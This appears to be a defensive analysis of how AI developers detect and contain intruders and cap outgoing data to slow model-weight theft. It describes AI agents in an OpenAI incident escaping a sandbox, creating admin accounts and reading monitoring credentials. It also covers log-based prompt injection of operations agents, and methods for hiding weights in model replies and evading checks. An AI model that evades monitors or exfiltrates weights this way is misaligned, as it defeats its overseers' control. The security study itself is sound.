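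Researchers at the security company Hacktron used AI to reach OpenAI users' accounts in under three days. One of them estimated that the same work would have taken two to three months without AI, which would make the AI-assisted attack at least 20 to 30 times as fast. This ratio is very rough because it relies on one researcher's guess, which nobody tested by doing the work without AI.

The three days presumably include the search for a way in. If so, most of that time counts as preparation, and an attacker who already knew a way in could have reached the accounts much sooner. Model weights should also be behind several more barriers than user accounts.

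Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, had two breaches in October 2026. A developer that puts its model weights on a supplier's machines depends on how quickly the supplier detects an intruder, even if the developer's own staff respond fast.

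## From alarm to containment

Raising an alert is only the second of six steps in containing an intruder. Software first has to record the intruder's first action, and then a rule or model has to raise an alert. Next, someone has to judge that the alert is real, and someone with authority has to decide what to do. Staff then have to revoke accounts or disconnect machines, and finally check that the intruder is gone. Detection time covers the first three steps, and response time covers the last three. A delay in any one step can cause the defender to fail the timing condition, even if the other five are quick.

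### Six steps and their published times

Monitoring software usually records activity within seconds. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a test network of 37 virtual machines in which the defending software collected new records every 30 seconds. But an attacker on a machine that sends no records can stay there indefinitely. The researchers deliberately left one machine unmonitored and started every attack from it, so the defenders could never fully remove the attacker.

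A simple rule can raise an alert almost at once, while a more complicated analysis takes longer. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. That would be too slow for the fastest thefts at ordinary companies, which took under five minutes.

Security teams usually judge alerts in tiers. A first-tier analyst either closes an alert or passes it to more experienced colleagues. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so closing a real one can delay the response far more than judging it slowly would.

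On 19 July 2026, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to stop the tests that had triggered an alert. That time includes both assessing the alert and deciding how to respond, which the published timeline doesn't separate. Another 7 hours and 18 minutes passed before staff deleted an administrator account that the agents had created that afternoon. OpenAI is now developing a tool that can halt all tests of a chosen type, or all agents of a chosen kind, at once.

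The final check is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's rebuilt package service was running early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach the internet through it failed around midday. About 35 hours later, agents got out through a different flaw. Jake Williams, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), criticised OpenAI for not adding monitoring to a service it knew its agents were targeting.

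The response to an intrusion isn't over until the defender has removed everything the intruder could use to return. On 19 July, the agents had a stolen key that could create new administrator logins, so deleting the existing logins wouldn't have kept them out. OpenAI began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage.

### How monitoring falls behind

Security teams often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes dividing the work among several AI agents. Far fewer can overwhelm a team.

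Suppose a developer's monitoring produces 60 alerts an hour, and three analysts each take ten minutes to handle one. Together they handle 18 an hour, so the backlog grows by 42 an hour. After two hours, 84 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait 84 / 18 ≈ 4.7 hours before anyone looks at it, by which time a two-hour theft would be over.

The developer would need ten analysts working without a break just to keep up, and more in practice. This is because alerts come in bursts, and an attack can cause one. A team that easily handles 15 alerts on a normal night will have the queue described above if an attack adds 45 an hour.

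If the team handles the most serious alerts first, an alert at the front of the queue waits only a few minutes, because one of the three analysts becomes free every 3 minutes and 20 seconds on average. But the team then depends on the alerts being sorted correctly, and may never read the ones at the back. Hugging Face overlooked signals of the July attack because nobody had raised their priority.

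The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the monitoring methods ordinary companies use may not be feasible at the speed data moves through an AI data centre. A developer could therefore get too many alerts from its office systems and too few from the machines that hold the model weights.

### Why nearly all alerts are false

Attacks are rare, so even a good detector mostly flags harmless events. In 2000, Axelsson applied this problem from probability theory to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

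Suppose a developer's systems record a million events a day, and ten of them belong to an attack. A detector catches 90% of the attack events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine attack events and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. The general formula is

**P(attack | alert) = d × b / [d × b + f × (1 − b)]**

where b is the base rate (the share of events that belong to an attack), d is the share of attack events that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless events that it flags.

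If the detector caught every attack event, the share of alerts that are real would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise that share to about 8%. This is why Axelsson calls the false alarm rate the limiting factor. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless event in 110,000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, writes that the data-mining detectors of Axelsson's time never got their false alarm rate below about one in a thousand, and that people still lack a clear idea of what counts as a "low" rate.

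Many of these alerts are what Tsegai and colleagues call "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly detects a suspicious pattern in legitimate activity. An engineer who copies a large file at two in the morning could be stealing it or working to meet a deadline. In the network that Nyberg and colleagues built, adding simulated staff who did ordinary office work roughly doubled the rate of false alerts.

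If a second detector with the same error rates flags the same activity, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, the chance of an attack rises from 0.9% to about 89%. Real detectors are rarely that independent, since one odd but innocent job may set off both. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies for how long to wait before acting, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting for a second signal also gives the attacker more time, and in a fast attack the defender may not be able to wait at all.

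Decoys also reduce the problem, because they produce very few harmless events for the detector to flag. OpenAI is adding some to its research network.

### AI that judges alerts

AI could clear the queue of alerts if its judgement were good enough. Tsegai and colleagues tested this with 1,247 alerts recorded on a company network during a four-day attack, 225 of which came from the attack itself. The AI model GPT-4.1 received one alert at a time, searched the network's records for evidence, and either closed the alert or passed it to an analyst. The model missed 40.4% of the attack alerts with the best of five common ways of organising its reasoning, and 70.2% with the worst.

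The model often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing was wrong. Four of the five methods closed at least 88% of attack alerts when none of the searches returned any records. Asking the model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one AI agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides between them. AIDA needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. In the invented queue, that would leave the three analysts with 11 alerts an hour instead of 60, below the 18 they can handle.

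The test was easier than it sounds, however. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. With hindsight, passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Only two alerts came from the attacker gaining higher permissions, so the test is weak evidence about the later stages of an attack.

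Attack alerts also made up 18% of the total, far more than most security teams see. AIDA passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If only ten alerts in 10,000 were real, the same error rate would produce about 117 false alarms alongside the nine or ten real alerts. Three analysts could still handle that many in a day, and it is far fewer than the original 10,000.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports good results from a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two smaller tests. In one, the model recognised every real attack and cleared 46 of 50 false alerts. In the other, it recognised four of five attacks and cleared 27 of 30 false alerts. Models have improved since, so a defender could probably do better now.

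There is much less evidence about how much time AI saves. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a drop from 7.5 to 6 minutes per alert, but the test used six invented alerts and simulated times. If AI cut the ten minutes per alert in the invented queue by the same fifth, the three analysts could handle 22 or 23 alerts an hour, and the queue would still grow quickly. To make a real difference, AI has to close most alerts without human help, which is also when its mistakes are hardest to notice.

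Another approach is to check an action before it happens. In OpenAI's system, a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions, then either blocks it or asks the user. When OpenAI ran this system on records of the July attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the attack, and the system hasn't faced attackers trying to get past it.

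### Cutting off access without waiting for a person

The case for automatic containment is that people are too slow to stop the fastest attacks. The AI agents that David Kennedy described finished their attack in 14 minutes, which is hardly enough time to wake someone. Software can end a login session, lock an account, block a machine's connections or hold an outgoing transfer within seconds. Staff can usually reverse these actions quickly if the alarm was false. Wiping a machine is much harder to undo, so there is more reason to wait for a person to approve it.

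Nyberg and colleagues tested automatic containment in 134 episodes, each lasting two hours. The defending software could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Five people with experience in analysing logs did the same job for comparison. The score added the damage from the attack to the cost of disrupting normal work, so lower is better. These are the averages with simulated staff at work:

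| Defender | Attack damage, wide-ranging attacker | Disruption, wide-ranging attacker | Total, wide-ranging attacker | Total, attacker heading for one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule that acts on every alert | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| AI | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| AI trained to expect false alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 5,812 |
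| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,956 |

All three automatic defenders greatly reduced the damage from attacks, but their false stops did a lot of harm. Against the attacker heading for one machine, using any of them did more harm overall than doing nothing. False alerts may also have delayed their response, since the defenders could take only one action every 30 seconds and the attacker kept moving while they dealt with the wrong machine.

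People did best overall because they were much better at ignoring false alerts. However, there were only five of them, and each defended one small network for two hours. They weren't woken in the middle of the night, and they didn't have 84 other alerts to read first.

The ranking also depends on how heavily the attack damage is counted. Against the attacker heading for one machine, the AI trained to expect false alerts would beat doing nothing if the damage counted about 3.4 times as much. A company might reasonably count the loss of its model weights far more heavily than that.

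### What a false stop costs

Large training runs can take weeks or months. Guo and Tomlinson note that the failure of a single machine can set off a chain of problems that halts one. Suppose a run uses 100,000 AI chips that cost $2 an hour each. If staff halt it for an hour, lose half an hour of work and need another hour to restart, the stop costs $500,000. The Foundation for American Innovation lists lost computing time as a complication in deciding how to contain an attack. Whoever orders the halt knows it will be expensive but may not know whether the attack is real.

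Longer stops are much more disruptive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company paused a late stage of training for its newest models after the July attack and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It reports "significant cost and delays" to the company's research.

A developer can reduce the work lost when it stops a training run. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and a halted run can restart from the latest one. Guo and Tomlinson also describe methods that repeat only the part of a step that was lost. But each checkpoint is another copy of the model to protect, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out.

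Keeping the training run going and cutting only its connection to the outside world may be cheaper still. Most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre, so the chips could keep working while staff investigate. This would stop a thief from sending out the weights, but it wouldn't stop a saboteur who was already inside. It also wouldn't work for a run spread across several sites that need to exchange data.

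The cost of a stop affects how sensitive the trigger should be. In an invented example, there is a 5% chance each year that someone tries to steal the weights, and a successful theft costs the developer $1 billion. The expected yearly cost is 5% × the share of thefts missed × $1 billion, plus the cost of false stops.

| Trigger | Thefts missed | False stops a year | Yearly cost if a stop halts training ($500,000) | Yearly cost if a stop cuts only the outside connection ($10,000) |
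|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2% | 50 | $26 million | $1.5 million |
| Medium | 10% | 5 | $7.5 million | $5.05 million |
| Insensitive | 40% | 0.5 | $20.25 million | $20 million |

If every stop halts training, the developer does best with the medium trigger, which misses one theft in ten. If a stop only cuts the outside connection, the best choice is the sensitive trigger, which misses one in fifty. Making stops less disruptive therefore improves security even if the detector stays the same.

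### Attackers who set off or disable the defence

Automatic containment also lets attackers disrupt a developer by causing false stops. Twenty stops at $500,000 each would cost $10 million, and the staff might then make the trigger less sensitive or turn it off, which would help a thief.

AI agents that manage computer systems can also be deceived by what they read. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed that attackers with no prior knowledge of a system could plant misleading information in its records and lead such agents to make harmful changes. The researchers also built a filter that reliably blocked these attacks in their experiments without affecting the agents' normal work.

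Attackers write some of the text in the logs, such as the names of files they create. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore recommends keeping that text separate from the information the system generates and never letting an AI agent treat it as instructions.

Attackers may also want the AI to do nothing. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes planted documents that make an agent repeatedly refuse to act, which can delay or prevent the right response. According to the survey, much of the evidence comes from general AI agents rather than agents that run networks, and it gives no estimate of how safe they are in real use.

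An attacker could also disable the monitoring. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alarm. A developer could treat any sensor that stops reporting as an alarm. But hardware in the newest data centres fails every day, so most of those sensors would be broken rather than sabotaged, and the base-rate problem would return.

These risks are a good reason to limit what an AI agent can do in an emergency, but a weaker reason to avoid simple automatic rules. A rule that cuts the connection when too much data leaves doesn't interpret any text, so an attacker can't use a deceptive message to get an exception. An attacker can still trigger the rule on purpose, but that only keeps the weights inside. People can also be deceived, as the phone calls to Twitter's employees showed.

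### Deciding before the attack

Some containment can happen without an alarm. If a login expires after an hour, someone who steals it at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average. The access tokens that OpenAI's agents obtained in July were valid for a year. IANS recommends short-lived credentials for AI agents, but these credentials help much less if the thief can renew them or has the key that creates new ones.

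Developers can also decide in advance who has the authority to stop which activities. In late June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test that had triggered an alert didn't have to be stopped. IANS recommends defining beforehand which behaviour counts as an incident and which machines or agents staff should then isolate. OpenAI's revised plan will specify who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff can already end an experiment themselves.

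OpenAI is also working on software that stops a test if nobody answers an alert within a short time. That would limit the response time even if everyone is asleep. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to give final approval for critical actions, such as deploying a new model. Emergency stops should be exempt from both this requirement and two-person approval.

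A team that hasn't practised its plan can only guess its response time. The Foundation for American Innovation wants developers to write response plans for theft of model weights, tampering with checkpoints and sabotage of training data. Drills should sometimes begin at night without warning, and the organisers should record the time of all six steps. Staff should cut the connection during the drill rather than simulate it, because that step took OpenAI more than seven hours.

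A few successful drills are weak evidence that a team can reliably contain an intruder. If a team does so within an hour in ten drills out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. It would need 59 successes in a row to bring that figure below 5%. Few companies will wake their staff for that many drills, but software can test the automatic parts every day. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. Developers could then save the full drills for the steps that depend on people, where the longest delays in July occurred.

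## How long it takes to copy model weights out

A developer that can't respond to an attack any faster can try to make the theft take longer. The most direct way is to cap the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold the model weights. A cap is one of very few software controls whose delay a developer can calculate in advance, because a thief can't send a file faster than the cap allows.

### Dividing the size by the speed

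Engineers usually measure files in bytes and connections in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. The copying time is

**time = file size in bits / speed in bits per second**

A 2-terabyte file of weights has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) per second, copying it takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits (10⁷ bits) per second, it takes 18.5 days. In the AI 2027 scenario, thieves take about three terabytes in under two hours, which requires a connection of at least 3.3 gigabits per second. If the connection were capped at 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take about four weeks.

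In July 2026, Hugging Face took 57.6 hours to detect and stop its intruders, and OpenAI took 281.6 hours. A cap on transfer speed would have had to be below 77 megabits per second at Hugging Face, and below 16 megabits per second at OpenAI, to prevent someone from copying a 2-terabyte file in that time. A developer that needs only 100 minutes to respond could allow 2.7 gigabits per second.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they use.

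However, the cap has to apply to all outgoing data combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own cap of 10 megabits per second, together they could send 2 terabytes in 160 seconds. A developer that keeps copies of the weights at several sites has the same problem on a smaller scale.

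### Thieves who want to stay unnoticed

A long copying time helps only if somebody notices the theft before it ends. If the chance of detection each day is p, and the days are independent, a thief who needs T days stays unnoticed throughout with probability

**(1 − p)^T**

With a 5% chance of detection a day, the chance of staying unnoticed for 18.5 days is 0.95^18.5, or about 39%.

| Cap | Data that can leave in a day | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Chance of staying unnoticed (5% detection a day) |
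|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 108 terabytes | 27 minutes | 99.9% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 10.8 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 99% |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.1 terabytes | 1.9 days | 91% |
| 10 megabits per second | 108 gigabytes | 18.5 days | 39% |
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 gigabytes | 185 days | under 0.01% |

An ordinary company achieves a detection rate of roughly 5% a day. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, which would correspond to about 4.8% a day if the rate were constant. Spies are much harder to find, with a median of 122 days in Mandiant's espionage cases, or less than 0.6% a day. At that rate, a thief would have a 90% chance of copying for 18.5 days unnoticed.

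This probability matters less for a fast attacker, who doesn't mind setting off an alarm. If the alarm goes off on the first day, the developer still has more than 17 days to cut the connection. A low enough cap slows the copying of weights so much that the developer no longer has to respond within minutes.

### A model of theft through ordinary replies

A company that sells access to a model can't cut off all outgoing data, because its customers need the model's replies. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider a thief who already controls the servers that answer customers. The developer inspects the traffic and allows only as much as its customers need, so the thief has to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies to accounts that the thief controls. The number of days this takes is

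**T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)**

M is the size of the model in bits, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief uses, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues call c the compression ratio, but the formula works only if c is the fraction of the original size that remains after compression. They use c = 1/32, which means the file is compressed 32-fold. The chance of finishing undetected is again (1 − p)^T.

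Their estimates are for a model of about the size they assume for GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers) that take up 3.6 terabytes. They allow the thief up to 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and up to a tenth of each reply. Putting those upper limits into the formula, with a 5% chance of detection a day, gives these results:

| What each account receives in a day | Time for the full file | Time for 1/32 of the size | Chance of success, full file | Chance of success, 1/32 of the size |
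|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | practically zero | under 0.01% |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 0.2% | 83% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours | 74% | 99% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | 99% | over 99.9% |

The second row shows that compression can cut a theft from months to days, which is the main finding of Brown and colleagues, who assume a detection rate of only 0.1% a day. At that rate, the thief in the second row would succeed 89% of the time even without compression, so compression would matter much less. Compression matters most when the developer's detection is good enough to catch a slow thief but not a quick one.

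The type of output matters even more than compression. An account that receives text, images, speech and video gets nearly 40,000 times as much data as one that receives only text. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send out the other finished outputs. The servers with the most valuable weights would then need to send only text, so their cap could be far lower.

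The model leaves out some things that would help the defender. Compressing the weights takes computing power on the developer's own machines, which somebody might notice. In the model, the daily chance of detection also stays the same however much data the thief sends. If the daily risk instead rose in proportion to speed, a thief who sent data ten times as fast would finish in a tenth of the time but run about ten times the risk each day, so the overall chance of getting caught would hardly change. If the daily risk rose faster than the speed, the thief would do better by going slowly.

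### How much compression the tests support

Brown and colleagues report that thieves could compress weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss. Their experiments support the lower end of that range better than the upper end.

Researchers compressed two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each parameter originally took up 16 bits. They then trained the compressed models further to recover lost performance, and tested both on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

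| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

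The claim of 16-fold compression is based on the smaller model, which was compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, or closer to 14-fold. It lost only 1.6 percentage points on the test but became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression. This may be because the researchers used only a twentieth as much text to repair it, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress.

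Brown and colleagues think larger models are easier to compress. They extrapolated their highest figure, 160 times for Llama-3-70B, from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, without fully testing what the compressed model could still do. Their estimates use 32-fold compression, which is slightly more than they tested for ability, and the smaller model had already lost eight points at 28 times. The model in their estimates is more than 250 times larger than the largest one they tested for ability.

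A developer should still plan for a thief compressing the weights substantially, because the thief may accept a somewhat worse model and can use a lot of computing power to repair it. If a thief can shrink a 2-terabyte file 16-fold, copying it under a 10-megabit-per-second cap takes 28 hours instead of 18.5 days. If the developer has a 5% chance of detecting the copying each day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed rises from 39% to 94%. To restore the original delay, the developer would have to lower the cap to about 0.6 megabits per second.

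Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of protecting the weights themselves. One was training a model to resist compression, which made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Another was regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces taken at different times wouldn't fit together. This worked less well than they had hoped because a thief could easily undo it for a single layer, though recovering a whole model that way was much harder.

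The third was a hidden mark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it without errors after further training. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. The mark could help a developer trace a stolen model, but it wouldn't delay the theft.

### How low a cap can go

If 100 million users each receive ten pages of text a day, the data centre sends out about 3 terabytes daily, an average of 278 megabits per second. At that rate, a 2-terabyte file of model weights would take 16 hours to send. Using the whole connection would cut off customers, who would soon complain, but a thief could use a tenth of it and finish in a week.

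The developer can lower the cap if it compresses the model's replies. Rinberg and colleagues (2026) used small language models to compress text from chatbot conversations to about a tenth of its size without losing any information. If a company could do this for all its replies, it could cut the cap to a tenth, and the 16 hours would become almost a week. Text generally compresses better than weights, so compression helps the defender more than a thief copying weights. But a thief stealing text could use the same tools to send more of it in the same number of bits, as Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge.

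They also tested a far stricter arrangement in which the most capable model sends out only the words "yes" and "no". A smaller model outside the protected area drafts an answer, asks the large model ten questions about it and revises it. Across eight sets of problems, this fixed between 7% and 72% of the small model's wrong answers to problems the large model could solve. But much of the improvement came from the small model rethinking its work. When it answered its own questions, it did almost as well in most of the tests and slightly better in two. The large model's answers never added more than about nine percentage points, so for now customers would lose most of what they are paying for.

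A company that uses its best model mainly for its own research can slow down copying much more easily. Limiting outgoing data to 342 megabytes a day would make a 2-terabyte model take a year to copy, even after 16-fold compression. That limit would still allow about 114,000 pages of plain text a day, which might be enough for a research team. The public service with 100 million users would need almost 9,000 times as much.

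### Checking that replies are genuine

A developer that can't lower its cap any further can try to reduce how much data a thief can hide in the traffic. A language model chooses its words partly at random, using randomness generated from a starting number called a seed. If the developer reruns the model on the same request with the same seed, it should get almost the same reply. A reply that carries hidden data will usually differ from the rerun.

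Rinberg and colleagues proposed a system in 2025 in which the developer logs every request, reply and random seed. A separate server reruns a random sample of the requests and flags replies that don't match the log. Small rounding differences between runs make about 2% of the tokens uncertain, so a thief who wants to pass the check can hide data only in those tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the information in the replies to carry out weights, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. For a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They say they aim to slow covert theft from "minutes and hours to days and years".

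Checking also takes fairly little compute, because a server can check a whole reply at once instead of generating it word by word. Suppose a service sends 500 million replies a day and a thief has tampered with 1% of them. Checking one reply in 5,000 would still pick out about 1,000 of the thief's replies each day. False alarms may be the larger burden. Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as below 1% in their summary but as 0.01% later in the paper, and a hundredfold difference would greatly change the investigators' workload.

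The 200-fold delay applies only to a thief who tries to pass the check. A fast attacker could ignore the check and send data at full speed until somebody intervened. To slow that attacker down, the developer would have to hold each reply until it passed the check, which Rinberg and colleagues mention as an option. Otherwise, the check only helps the developer detect the theft sooner.

The method also assumes that the thief can't control the checking server or the logs and can't predict which replies the server will check. The tests used ordinary chat requests. A thief could look for unusual requests that leave more room for hidden data, and nobody yet knows how much the best of them would leave.

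Anthropic has started to put the idea into practice. In the October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company says it built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that replies come from a specific set of weights. It also began adding digital signatures to all model output that moves through its internal systems, which has revealed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic hasn't said how much these measures would slow a thief.

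### Caps in practice

In May 2025, Anthropic aimed to lower its limits on outgoing data until a thief would struggle to finish copying the model weights before anyone noticed, even after breaking through most of its other controls. It also found that it had to learn how data was leaving its systems to set the limits, which improved its detection and response. Anthropic hasn't published the rate it allows, so outsiders can't calculate how long copying its models' weights would take.

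The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues doesn't set a number for the hardware cap either. Each developer would choose a rate based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and would regularly test whether data can get out.

Their approach assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and they want other controls wherever that isn't true. To keep the output small, they suggest that developers could place systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area, remove the model's written reasoning from its replies, or send out only summaries of results. The most capable model could also write a short plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the protected area would carry out.

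RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND says developers could build such sites now with proven technology, but the limited connections and fixed software would make them unsuitable for most purposes. A diode doesn't limit how much data travels in the permitted direction, so the link that carries replies out would presumably still need a cap.

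In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built test environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolation in the near future. It had put less effort into the corresponding physical security.

### Where the calculation stops

All these times assume that the cap stays in place during the attack. If a thief can raise it from 10 megabits to 10 gigabits per second, copying takes 27 minutes instead of 18.5 days. Even if the cap is built into the hardware, a forgotten backup connection or a supplier's uncapped network would have the same effect, so the developer has to find every way out.

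A cap on outbound data does almost nothing to protect research secrets, because the files are so small. Ten kilobytes of notes would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second connection in eight milliseconds. Even under a cap of 342 megabytes a day, spread evenly, they would take only 2.5 seconds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead recommend dividing the research into compartments, so that few people or systems hold a complete idea.

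Sabotage doesn't require copying any data out. An intruder could also use the model where it is, sending it requests and taking only the answers. A 10-megabit connection can carry 36 million pages of text a day, so a cap at that speed would hardly limit the intruder. This kind of theft ends when the developer cuts off the intruder's access, but a thief with a complete copy of the model could keep using it.

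A cap on network bandwidth doesn't slow thieves who carry the weights out on a disk, so only doors, searches and guards can stop them. Someone who takes ten minutes to carry a full 2-terabyte drive out of the building has moved the data at an average of 27 gigabits per second.
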